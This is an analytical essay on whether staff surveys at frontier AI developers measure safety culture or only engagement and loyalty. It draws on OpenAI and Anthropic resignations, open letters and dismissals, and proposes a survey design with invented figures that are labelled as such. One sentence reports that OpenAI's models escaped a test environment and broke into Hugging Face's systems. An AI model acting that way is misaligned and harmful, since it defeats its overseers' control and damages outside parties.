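On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He returned five days after his dismissal.

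An engagement survey would rarely find nine in ten people agreeing so strongly, but it is hard to say what they agreed on. Some were attached to Altman, and some were angry at how the board had acted. Employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and was unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart. Some may also have felt pressure to sign because colleagues could notice who hadn't.

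The signatories also accused the directors of undermining OpenAI's mission, and complained that the board had told managers that destroying the company could be consistent with it. The directors ran a nonprofit whose legal purpose was that mission, so both sides could claim to be defending it.

The letter is therefore evidence of loyalty and of some enthusiasm for the mission. It is weak evidence about safety climate, because the board had not publicly given a specific safety reason for staff to accept or reject. Even loyalty would have been hard to measure with a morale survey that week, since some respondents would have taken "I trust the leadership here" to refer to the directors and others to Altman.

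Two people who sided with Altman's supporters led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, and both left within six months. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter. Jan Leike publicly called on the board to resign.

### Who leaves, and what that does to an average

Leike resigned in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported his complaint that the company's safety culture had come second to its products. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Sutskever, who had led a team with Leike and left the same week, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial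 AI.

Friendly farewells from that period are weak evidence, though. OpenAI had been requiring departing staff to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which were often most of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, refused to sign, and the practice became public that May. In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they gave few details about those concerns. An employee who likes her team and manager can score high on any morale survey and still not feel safe raising concerns, because a contract stops her from speaking.

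More people followed that summer. Fortune (2024) named eight, including the cofounder John Schulman. Not all of them blamed OpenAI's safety practices, but departures like these can distort a survey even when only some of those leaving are worried about safety. Suppose that in a team of 30, six members rate the company's safety at 2 out of 5 and 24 rate it at 4. If the six resign, the average rises from 3.6 to 4.0 even though nothing else at the company has changed. If those six were also the least happy, the engagement score rises too. Safety and engagement scores would then move together from one year to the next because of who had left, even without a halo effect or better management.

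Two resignations in February 2026 had less to do with launches and tests. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let "our values govern our actions", according to The New Indian Express' *AI insiders warn of existential risks and human cost*. His remark bears directly on safety culture, but the passages quoted in the article don't name a decision that went wrong, and he was describing pressures across society as well as inside organizations.

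Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising. Users had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and she warned that the company could use this archive to manipulate them, according to CNN (2026). Whether employees would count this as a safety concern in a survey depends on what they take "safety" to mean. An employee who thought it meant only dangerous capabilities could share Hitzig's objection and still give OpenAI the highest safety score.

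### 1,134 signatures

On 28 July 2026 employees of several competing developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement does not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It came soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

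A copy of the list made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The total passed 1,200 the next day, and the number from OpenAI later reached 394.

These counts support opposite rankings of the companies. Anthropic's 533 signatures could mean that its staff take the danger most seriously, or that they are the most alarmed by what they see at work. The counts also aren't adjusted for company size. Google employs far more people than the other three AI developers would need to build their models, and most of its employees don't work on AI.

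Employees at either company could also sign without being disloyal to management, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The statement mainly records beliefs about the technology and the industry, which safety climate scales are supposed to leave out. A morale survey that July would have missed these beliefs too, because people can be proud of their own company and still fear the race it is in.

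The signatories had very different attitudes to their employers. Jacob Coxon signed as an Anthropic employee and resigned in protest about six weeks later. Jasmine Wang signed as an OpenAI employee, and OpenAI dismissed her about two months later. Leike signed too, now at Anthropic, along with Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov, who were among the eight leavers Fortune named in 2024. So some of the people who might have lowered OpenAI's safety score now answer Anthropic's surveys. They may rate Anthropic generously because they compare it with OpenAI, or strictly because they care enough about safety to have changed jobs over it.

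Nearly a quarter of the signatories (267) stayed anonymous, even though the statement is mild and senior executives had endorsed it. Some may only have wanted to avoid online abuse or trouble with a future employer. Their anonymity is still a reason to doubt that everyone answers frankly when a company's human resources department sends the questionnaire.

### Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

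Coxon left Anthropic in early September 2026 after three years in AI research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune (2026), he thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were locked in a race. He thought neither company was acting responsibly.

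If he is right, a company can be full of people who understand the danger and still put speed first. A questionnaire about how worried staff are would rank Anthropic above OpenAI, but the scores would not show that he thought both companies put speed first after working at each. His evidence is limited, because he had been at Anthropic for only four months, in a job that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls low-level. The 330 signatures from OpenAI are also some evidence against his view of its staff, although the signatories were a minority of the company.

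Some colleagues who agreed with Coxon about the danger stayed. Coxon had written that the teams building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment work, answered that he and others there do worry about this, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next ten years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A person who holds that view can still be absorbed in the work, perhaps because of it. Such an employee would be both engaged and afraid, but would look contented in a survey that measured only engagement.

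Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, counted two current Anthropic employees who publicly agreed with Coxon. Their posts are evidence that some staff think the company is not careful enough, but also that staff can say so. Posts by OpenAI staff can be read the same way. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher there, posted on 10 September that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say it.

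Korbak's post is probably the clearest public example of general satisfaction with a company diverging from comfort in raising concerns. That day, he would presumably have scored the company poorly on the first and very highly on the second. A halo effect would have brought the two scores closer together.

### An essay about culture from inside the safety process

David Robinson's complaint was about culture in the strict sense. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped draft its Preparedness Framework (the policy for handling dangerous capabilities) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. After resigning, he published an essay in the Atlantic in autumn 2026 titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

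He objected to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, the company was rushing from one launch to the next without the care he thought necessary. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear plants and airports, with layers of redundancy so that one human error does not lead to disaster. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes his view that the debate has to go deeper than particular rules or laws. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed to fight for a change of thinking, but that the pace made this nearly impossible.

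OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had recently cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model often ignored instructions. Robinson had seen a dozen launches go ahead, but neither those launches nor the cancelled one shows much alone about whether OpenAI stops when it should. Judging that would require knowing how many of the dozen launches gave the company a reason to stop, and nobody has published that figure.

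Robinson helped write the safety framework and would have done very well on a quiz about it, so the knowledge items in the European code's survey could not have detected his objection. A morale survey might have been misleading, because the habit he criticized, working from one launch to the next, can be exciting and absorbing and so could raise the engagement score.

### Three dismissals and two meanings of trust

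On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. The following week the three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and each gave an account of events.

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said he had tried to follow policies that the company was still writing. OpenAI had told him that his communication with METR was the reason for his dismissal, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
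- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping the reasoning of AI models open to monitoring. He said senior people supported this, and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove it, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the statement at length but gives no details of the breach, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

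For safety climate, the beliefs of the remaining staff matter more than the merits of the case. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who don't know what the three did may decide that talking to outside evaluators is bad for their careers. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak and were left guessing what was allowed. They had just lost their jobs, so they are hardly neutral. But Korbak had publicly praised OpenAI's openness three weeks earlier, which makes it harder to dismiss the letter as the product of a long-standing grudge.

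The letter also expresses strong loyalty to OpenAI. The three called its mission "central to our lives", said they were immensely proud of having worked there, and urged their former colleagues to hold the company to its mission. They ended by saying that OpenAI is nothing without its people, a line staff had posted during the campaign for Altman in 2023. People trying to persuade a company have a reason to sound devoted to it, so the warmth may be partly tactical. Even so, a survey that used pride in the company as a sign of satisfaction with its safety would have wrongly counted them as satisfied.

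OpenAI and the researchers both appealed to trust, but OpenAI meant being able to rely on staff to protect confidential information, while the researchers meant that people working on risks have to be able to talk freely, including with outsiders. Staff surveys often include a statement like "There is a high level of trust here", and after October two OpenAI employees could both have rated it 2 out of 5 for opposite reasons.

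The timing of a survey would also have mattered. A survey in September would have been taken while Korbak felt free to complain, and a company that surveys once a year would have kept quoting the result long after the dismissals. A survey in October could have missed the change, because employees who had become afraid to speak might also have been afraid to say so on a company form.

### Warnings that reached the top

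In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, published in November, cited five people familiar with the matter, who described years of staff warnings about lax controls against the theft of OpenAI's technology and spying. Staff had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

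These employees did speak up to the most senior people available. They might have given OpenAI a good score on a question about comfort in raising concerns, but that score would not have measured whether anyone acted on the concerns. Their accounts are anonymous and give only one side of the story. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and one of the sources said an executive had reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security in August.

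The dismissed researchers had also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. Apollo Research, another of the four, cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm it. The assessors are there to study how models behave, so they would learn about staff opinion only incidentally. This is still the closest any outsider has come to hearing staff opinion first-hand, but most of what the assessors hear may stay private.

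### When the mission is about safety

Staff at an AI developer have more trouble than most separating belief in the mission from their view of the company's safety practices, because the mission is partly a promise about safety. A hospital cleaner, by contrast, can believe in curing the sick without having any view on whether the hospital reports its errors.

OpenAI's 2018 charter gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". The mission statement doesn't mention safety, although an AI that caused a catastrophe would obviously fail it. A separate part of the charter commits OpenAI to doing the research needed to make such AI safe, and to no longer competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to building it first. Anthropic includes safety in the mission itself,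 which the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026 gives as ensuring that the world "safely makes the transition through transformative AI".

"I believe in our mission" is therefore partly a safety item at both companies, and more directly so at Anthropic. But agreement with it could mean at least three things:

- The goal is good. Hardly anyone would disagree that the arrival of powerful AI should be safe or should benefit everybody.
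- Building the most capable models is a sensible way to reach the goal. Coxon seems to have rejected this, while sharing the fear behind Anthropic's mission.
- The company is living up to it. Korbak and colleagues believed in OpenAI's mission and asked others to hold the company to it, which suggests they had doubts.

Only the third has much to do with safety culture, and neither mission statement settles whether a safety check or a launch takes priority when the two conflict.

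Conversely, the safety item "We take safety seriously here" partly measures loyalty. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that has long presented itself as the more responsible one, as Huamani notes. An employee there who disagrees with the statement is criticizing the company's reputation and perhaps her own reasons for joining. She may also have heard the approved answer. Anthropic recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", which could go into a safety climate questionnaire almost unchanged. A high score on that item might mean that employees had seen managers do this, or that they had read the announcement.

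Companies have a commercial reason to encourage the second kind of answer. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that developers fear their staff will conclude that the companies are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. He is campaigning for more pressure on the companies, but the incentive he describes is plausible given how many signatories of a statement about AI risk work for them.

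This makes the overlap harder to interpret at an AI developer than in a quarry or a hospital. Shared items, one of the four explanations for a high correlation, partly account for it, even if no sentence appears on both forms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's survey had the same problem. Removing the mission items from the engagement survey would lower the correlation, but answers to "we take safety seriously" would still reflect loyalty.

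### Burnout among people who test AI models

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that stress and burnout were spreading among people who work on advanced AI. The report featured the AI Security Institute most prominently. The institute is a directorate of the British government's science and technology department, and it tests companies' models rather than developing its own. According to summaries of the report in Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* and Babel's *FT*, several institute staff had gone on sick leave because of stress. Sources blamed tight deadlines for testing unreleased models and fear of what the models could do. Specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially worried.

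The summaries also mention staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who had complained publicly of similar problems, and researchers who had resigned because of the strain. The evidence comes from a handful of unnamed sources and people willing to complain, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

It does describe people with low morale and very high concern for safety, a combination that a simple halo effect would not produce. A former employee of the Institute told the newspaper that believing you work on the world's most important problem can lead to a stressful and sometimes toxic workplace. If so, enthusiasm for the mission would lower job satisfaction. A survey that averaged pride in the mission with job satisfaction would then combine a high score with a low one, and morale would look reasonably good.

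But an employee's concern for safety does not show that the organization acts on it. According to Kommersant's summary, the shortage of time also makes checks worse, and the loss of experienced testers reduces what an institute can check. Low morale could therefore be a sign of worse safety, since the same deadlines could cause both.

A developer that adjusted its safety scores for engagement would misjudge such a team. Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.48 across teams, as in the earlier example, and have the same spread. A team of exhausted testers scores 1.5 points below average on engagement and 0.5 below average on safety. Its low engagement alone predicts a safety score 0.72 below average, so its adjusted safety score is 0.22 above average. If the deadlines that exhausted the testers also made them skip checks, the adjustment would hide a real safety problem.

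## A survey design that separates safety culture from engagement at an AI developer

Once a survey is finished, an analyst can't find out why its safety and engagement scores moved together, so a company can learn more by planning for that question beforehand. The study below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented except those with a named source.

The example company has 1,800 staff in 150 teams of 12. It wants to know whether its safety score measures anything beyond engagement and belief in the mission.

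### Writing the statements

The questionnaire has 18 statements, six each on engagement, mission enthusiasm and safety climate. They come in sets of three about the same occasion.

| Occasion | Engagement | Mission enthusiasm | Safety climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | "Preparing a training run absorbs me." | "The models we train will do the good this company promises." | "When a safety test is unresolved, my team's training run waits." |
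| A launch | "I have plenty of energy in the weeks before a launch." | "Each launch brings the company closer to its purpose." | "My team moves a launch date when a safety result is unclear." |
| A technical dispute | "A hard technical argument leaves me energized." | "I would give up a weekend to a hard problem if it served our purpose." | "When someone on my team objects on safety grounds, work stops until they get an answer." |

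An employee who answers from general warmth towards the company will give all three consecutive statements about the same score. One who reads them closely may love the weeks before a launch and still report that the launch date never moves. The safety statements describe a trade-off in AI work, for the reasons Zohar gave about priority and because "safety" on its own could be read as fire safety. Vague wording is also a problem because, according to Podsakoff and colleagues, people answer an ambiguous statement by a rule of thumb of their own and may use the same rule for several statements in a row.

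The safety statements also need a sixth answer, "this has not come up", so that a team like Team B doesn't have to guess what it would do. If most of a team chooses this answer, the company should report no safety score for that team, because a blank is more informative to the board than a 4.4 based on guesses.

Some features of a questionnaire can make two scales look more distinct than they are:

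- **Grouping.** Podsakoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which similar statements correlated at 0.62 when they were next to each other and at 0.35 when they were at least six places apart. Six safety statements on one page would therefore look like a tight, separate scale partly because of the page. The proposed survey shuffles all 18.
- **Negative wording.** Statements such as "Deadlines override safety checks here" often form a factor of their own simply because they are negative. If they were all in the safety scale, safety would separate from engagement for that reason alone.
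- **Response formats.** In studies of helpfulness at work and performance ratings, the link between the two was 39% stronger when both scales had the same number of answer points. Different formats for safety and engagement could therefore lower their correlation without any difference in content. The survey uses one five-point scale throughout, which makes the test harder to pass.

The pairing also carries the opposite risk. Podsakoff and colleagues warn that people answer nearly identical statements consistently, so the paired statements refer to the same occasion in different wording. People also tend to agree with statements that sound good. In a 1953 study that Podsakoff and colleagues cite, judges rated how socially desirable each statement in a personality test was, and the ratings correlated at 0.87 with how likely people were to endorse it. A few employees who aren't taking the survey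 could rate the 18 statements in the same way, and the company could then rewrite the most flattering ones.

The safety statements use "my team" because the company wants to compare teams. A statement's *referent* is the person or group it is about. *Change the Referent* (Wallace et al., 2016) discusses the composition models that set out how individual answers relate to a quality of the group. The average of twelve answers about "I" describes twelve people, who may not have the same view of how their team works.

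### Dividing the questions within a team

In 100 randomly chosen teams out of the 150, a random half of the members gets the safety statements and the other half gets the engagement and mission statements. Each of these teams' safety scores then comes from different people than its engagement score.

The idea comes from Ostroff, Kinicki and Clark (2002), in *Substantive and operational issues of response bias across levels of analysis*. They asked 8,052 employees of 71 hotels to rate the climate, their work environment and their satisfaction. They compared correlations between individuals with correlations between hotels, with and without splitting the respondents. They found response bias at more than one level, so averaging the answers had not removed it. They recommend splitting the sample in half whenever researchers correlate group averages.

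Team averages keep some of the bias because the same people produce both scores, so one person who marks everything 5 raises both. Suppose that differences between teams account for 20% of the variation in answers, and each person's halo accounts for another 30% on both scales. If everyone answers both scales, the halo adds about 0.09 to the correlation between team scores in teams of 12, and about 0.19 in teams of four. Splitting the team so that each person answers only one scale removes this effect.

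The split also lowers the reliability of a team's score, from 0.75 to 0.60 on the same assumptions, because six people now produce each score instead of 12. If the two team scores correlate at 0.39, the usual correction for unreliability gives 0.39 ÷ 0.60, or 0.65. With 100 teams, the margin of error runs from about 0.35 to 0.91. The split therefore gives a cleaner but much less precise estimate, and whether it is worthwhile for teams of 12 is a close call.

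Splitting a team between the safety and engagement statements doesn't remove a halo effect that the whole team shares. If everyone on Team B admires the founders, that admiration can raise the safety scores from one half of the team and the engagement scores from the other. Podsakoff and colleagues add that a team average is meaningful only if answers within the team agree enough and differ enough from other teams' answers.

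The split is practical at a company where staff may be nervous, because the analyst needs to know only which team a form came from, and nobody has to log in with a personal identifier as the grocery workers did. But six is a small group, so the company should let an outside firm hold the forms.

The other 50 teams, 600 people, answer all 18 statements because the next few tests compare one person's answers across scales. This makes them more exposed to the shared-method problem, though a break during the survey might help. Podsakoff and colleagues describe unpublished experiments by Rubenstein and colleagues, in which a 7.5-minute distracting task halfway through a survey lowered 20 of 39 correlations as much as using a second source or a two-week gap did, including all four correlations between two attitudes. Oddly, a ten-minute task did this for only 12, so the result needs repeating before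 anyone relies on it.

### A scale that should correlate with nothing

All staff also rate a *marker scale*, four statements on a subject with no serious connection to safety or engagement, such as "The signs in our building make rooms easy to find". If people who rate the safety statements highly also rate these highly, the likely reason is a habit in how they answer surveys or a general fondness for the company.

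Podsakoff and colleagues give three conditions for a good marker variable, taken from Richardson and colleagues. Researchers should choose it in advance, it should have no theoretical link to the main scales, and it should resemble them in content and format. Studies often break the first condition by picking an unrelated variable afterwards, which lets the analyst choose one that gives a convenient result.

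The simplest correction subtracts the marker's correlation:

adjusted correlation = (observed correlation − marker correlation) ÷ (1 − marker correlation)

Suppose safety and engagement scores correlate at 0.68 among the 600 people, and the marker's smallest correlation with either scale is 0.20. The adjusted correlation is 0.48 ÷ 0.80, or 0.60. A version based on factor analysis is better because it can account for the bias affecting some statements more than others.

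The marker would catch an employee who ticks 5 out of habit. It would probably miss Team B's reasoning that a company with such a good purpose must be careful. Podsakoff and colleagues call such beliefs about what goes with what *implicit theories*. They doubt that a marker can control for them, because it has to be unrelated to the subjects being studied, and nobody has a theory that links signs to safety. The mission statements are more useful because they measure the suspected source of the inflation directly. But subtracting them from the safety score would over-control, so the company should report the two side by side.

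### One factor or three

The analyst can now test whether the 18 answers reflect one opinion or three by comparing two models. The first has a single factor for all the statements, and the second has separate factors for engagement, mission and safety that are allowed to correlate.

Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, reviewed how articles from 2013 to 2016 in three leading journals on organizations assessed discriminant validity. The most common technique was to compare a model with one that has fewer factors. In the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, 43 of the 73 studies that assessed discriminant validity used this technique.

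Research has found that studies often compare the wrong models. A three-factor model can easily beat a single-factor model even if only one of its factors is distinct. For example, belief in the mission might separate from the rest while safety and engagement remain practically the same thing. The company should therefore test the three-factor model against each of the three models that merge one pair of factors. The comparison with the model that merges safety and engagement is the one that matters.

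Even that comparison tests only whether the correlation between two factors is exactly 1. With enough respondents, it will reject that hypothesis when the true correlation is 0.98, a difference too small to matter. Albritton, who reviewed 849 articles from five journals and ran a simulation with 325,000 iterations, also questions how well this kind of factor analysis identifies scales that measure a single thing.

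A better fit for the three-factor model does not rule out method bias either. Podsakoff and colleagues point out that this result shows how well the researcher's model fits, and the answers can still contain a lot of shared method variance. They recommend against the single-factor test altogether, including the 50% rule that the Guangdong nurses' study relied on.

### How close is too close

A better question is how strongly safety and engagement correlate once the noise is gone. The *heterotrait-monotrait ratio* (HTMT) is a popular way to answer it from the correlations between single statements:

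HTMT = average correlation between safety and engagement statements ÷ √(average correlation among safety statements × average correlation among engagement statements)

Suppose the average correlation is 0.545 between two safety statements, 0.545 between two engagement statements, and 0.423 between a safety statement and an engagement statement. The ratio is 0.423 ÷ 0.545, or 0.78. Henseler and colleagues, who introduced the ratio in 2015, suggested cutoffs of 0.85 and 0.90, so the company's survey would pass under either.

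The ratio needs only one questionnaire, although its name suggests Campbell and Fiske's comparison of several methods. Rönkkö and Cho prove that it is the old correction for unreliability, calculated with the oldest reliability formula, which assumes that all the statements in a scale are equally good. When they simulated scales with one strong, one middling and one weak statement, a true correlation of 0.80 came out at 0.88 on average. Statements about particular events may be uneven in this way, since some teams train models and others only launch them. *HTMT2* presents a revised ratio that has less of this bias but works only if all the correlations between statements are positive.

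Rönkkö and Cho prefer to estimate the correlation between the two factors directly and look at the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval.

| Upper limit of the correlation | Verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | No problem | There is no evidence of a problem, which is weaker than proof that none exists |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | Marginal | Treating the scales as distinct is probably safe, but the researcher should discuss the overlap |
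| 0.90 to 1 | Moderate | The researcher should check earlier studies before interpreting the scores |
| 1 or more | Severe | The data cannot tell the scales apart |

With 600 respondents, an estimate of 0.78 would have an upper limit of roughly 0.82. This result would be classed as "marginal", although it would pass a simple cutoff of 0.85. With 100 respondents, the same estimate would have an upper limit close to 0.90.

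The limits are conventions that Rönkkö and Cho took from what researchers had already accepted, and they argue that no simulation can supply the right ones. Their examples include job satisfaction and organizational commitment, which another team accepted as distinct in 1991 at a correlation of 0.78. Le and colleagues could hardly tell the same pair apart at 0.91.

A single statement that measures both safety and engagement can also push the estimate up. For example, a safety statement such as "My manager thanks me when I raise a concern" would partly measure how people feel about their work. In Rönkkö and Cho's simulations, where the true correlation was 0.70, one such statement raised the estimate to about 0.82 and two raised it to 0.89. The estimate returned to about 0.70 when the model accounted for the overlap. The company should look for such statements before concluding that its staff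 can't tell safety from engagement.

None of these techniques can correct for respondents' mood on the day, because everyone answered only once. They also can't distinguish a halo effect from a common cause.

### How much of the score is about safety

A *bifactor model* splits each answer into parts due to a general factor behind all 18 statements, a factor specific to one scale, and noise. Suppose each of the six safety statements loads 0.65 on the general factor and 0.35 on the safety factor. The two factors are independent, so two safety statements correlate at 0.65² + 0.35², or 0.545. If the engagement statements have the same loadings, a safety statement correlates with an engagement statement at 0.65², or 0.423. These correlations gave an HTMT of 0.78.

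When the company adds up the six answers, each factor's contribution to the variance of the total is the square of the sum of its loadings.

| Source of variation in the safety score | Calculation | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor | (6 × 0.65)² | 15.21 | 68% |
| Safety factor | (6 × 0.35)² | 4.41 | 20% |
| Noise | 6 × (1 − 0.65² − 0.35²) | 2.73 | 12% |
| Total | | 22.35 | 100% |

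A general opinion accounts for 68% of the variation in the score, and only about 20% is specific to safety. Together they give a total reliability of 0.88, which most survey firms would consider high. That reliability shows that the score measures something consistently, not that it mainly measures safety.

Adding more statements of the same kind hardly helps. With 12 statements, reliability rises to about 0.93, but the safety-specific share rises only to 21%. Better statements would help much more. If each one loaded 0.50 on the general factor and 0.55 on the safety factor, reliability would stay at 0.88 and the safety-specific share would rise to 48%. It is uncertain whether concrete wording can achieve these loadings, because scores on industry-specific questionnaires still correlated strongly with people's relationships with their boss.

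Psychologists who study mental illness have used this model heavily and argued about it. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues note that hundreds of studies support a single general factor behind psychiatric symptoms, mostly on the basis of the model's good fit. But the bifactor model is flexible enough to fit very different datasets, so a good fit is weak evidence that a general factor exists. *Appropriate Use of Bifactor Analysis in Psychopathology Research* defends the model for some questions but agrees that overall fit is a poor way to judge it.

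In the invented survey, a model with three factors that correlate at 0.78 produces the same correlations between statements as the bifactor model with one general factor and three specific ones. The statements measure three related qualities in the first model, but one broad opinion with three small additions in the second. Both models fit the 600 forms equally well, and a larger sample would not show which is right.

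Markon (2019) notes that bifactor models are central to the study of method effects, such as the effect of who supplied the information, so the general factor may come from the method itself. Strauss and Preacher cite a 2021 study of school staff, grouped into schools and districts, in which a bifactor model supported an overlap between depression and exhaustion. Grouping also matters at the AI company, because the 20% describes individual scores. If much of the general factor is personal mood, averaging over a team would raise safety's share.

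### Checking the scores against records

The analyses so far compare survey answers only with other survey answers. The company also has records of safety tests with failed or unclear results. Two outsiders who haven't seen the survey could read the file on each of these tests and rate what happened next, for example whether work waited for an explanation, went ahead with a written exception from someone entitled to grant it, or simply went ahead. The list of tests should come from the automated logs, because a careless team may never report an unclear result. Each team's average rating is the outcome measure.

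The scores come from the split teams. Suppose that, after the correction for unreliability, the safety and engagement scores correlate at 0.65 with each other. Safety correlates at 0.40 with the outcome and engagement at 0.45. A regression then finds the weight that best predicts the outcome for each score when the other is held constant:

safety weight = (0.40 − 0.65 × 0.45) ÷ (1 − 0.65²) = 0.19

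engagement weight = (0.45 − 0.65 × 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.65²) = 0.33

Engagement alone explains 0.45², or about 20%, of the variation in how teams handled unclear tests. The engagement and safety scores together explain about 22%, so the company could have predicted its teams' conduct almost as well without the safety survey.

This *incremental prediction* can differ greatly even when the overlap is the same. If safety had correlated with the outcome at 0.50 and engagement at 0.30, the weights would have been 0.53 and −0.04, and safety would have added 0.16 to R².

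A gain of 0.02 is also hard to detect. Even with noise-free scores, the company would need roughly 300 teams to have a good chance of distinguishing it from zero. With 100 teams, the margin of error puts the safety weight of 0.19 anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.42, a range that includes both no predictive value and a weight equal to engagement's. Teams without any unclear tests have no outcome to analyse, so the usable sample would be smaller than 100. The regression also favours whichever score has less noise, so a short, inconsistent safety scale could get a smaller weight than a more reliable engagement scale that is less relevant.

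A small gain doesn't prove that the safety score measures nothing beyond engagement, because holding engagement constant may be over-control. The reasonable conclusion would be that this survey hasn't shown that the score adds anything.

### When nearly everyone is enthusiastic

Frontier developers recruit people who believe in the work, and those who stop believing often leave. Enthusiasm therefore varies less among their staff. This lowers its correlations with other survey measures, an effect called *range restriction*.

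Suppose that enthusiasm correlates with safety scores at 0.60 across a broad mix of workplaces. It then accounts for 0.36 of the variation in the scores, and everything else accounts for 0.64. If enthusiasm has half the usual spread at an AI company, it contributes a quarter as much variation, or 0.09, because variation is the square of spread. Everything else still contributes 0.64, so the total is 0.73 and the correlation falls to the square root of 0.09 ÷ 0.73, or 0.35.

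A correlation of 0.35 would pass every test described above. The company might then announce that its safety survey is clearly distinct from enthusiasm, even though the same questionnaire would give 0.60 elsewhere and people answer it the same way in both places. Enthusiasm would also still be raising the company's scores. If its staff are on average one standard deviation more enthusiastic than workers elsewhere, using the standard deviation among workers generally, their safety scores will be 0.6 of a standard deviation higher for that reason alone. The correlation within the company doesn't show this because the increase is nearly the same for everyone.

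Rönkkö and Cho illustrate how a limited range can mislead with two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below it. Each shows zero outside its range, so their readings correlate at only about 0.45 even though both measure temperature. A five-point scale on which most staff choose 5 has a similar fault, because keen staff and devoted staff get the same score.

The company can check for the problem by comparing the spread of its engagement and mission scores with figures from other employers. If the spread is half as wide, reversing the calculation turns the correlation of 0.35 back into 0.60. This correction assumes that enthusiasm affects answers in the same way at every level, which is uncertain at the extremes. The company can widen the range more directly by surveying people who left in the past year. Departments such as finance and facilities may also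 include more people who see the company as just an employer, though staff there see fewer safety decisions.

### Teams instead of companies

There are too few frontier AI developers for a useful comparison between companies, though regulators and journalists would presumably prefer one. If five developers took the survey and their safety and engagement scores correlated at 0.60, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.60 to 0.97. With 100 teams, the same correlation would have a range of 0.46 to 0.71. Companies also differ in size, age, products and leadership, and five companies are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

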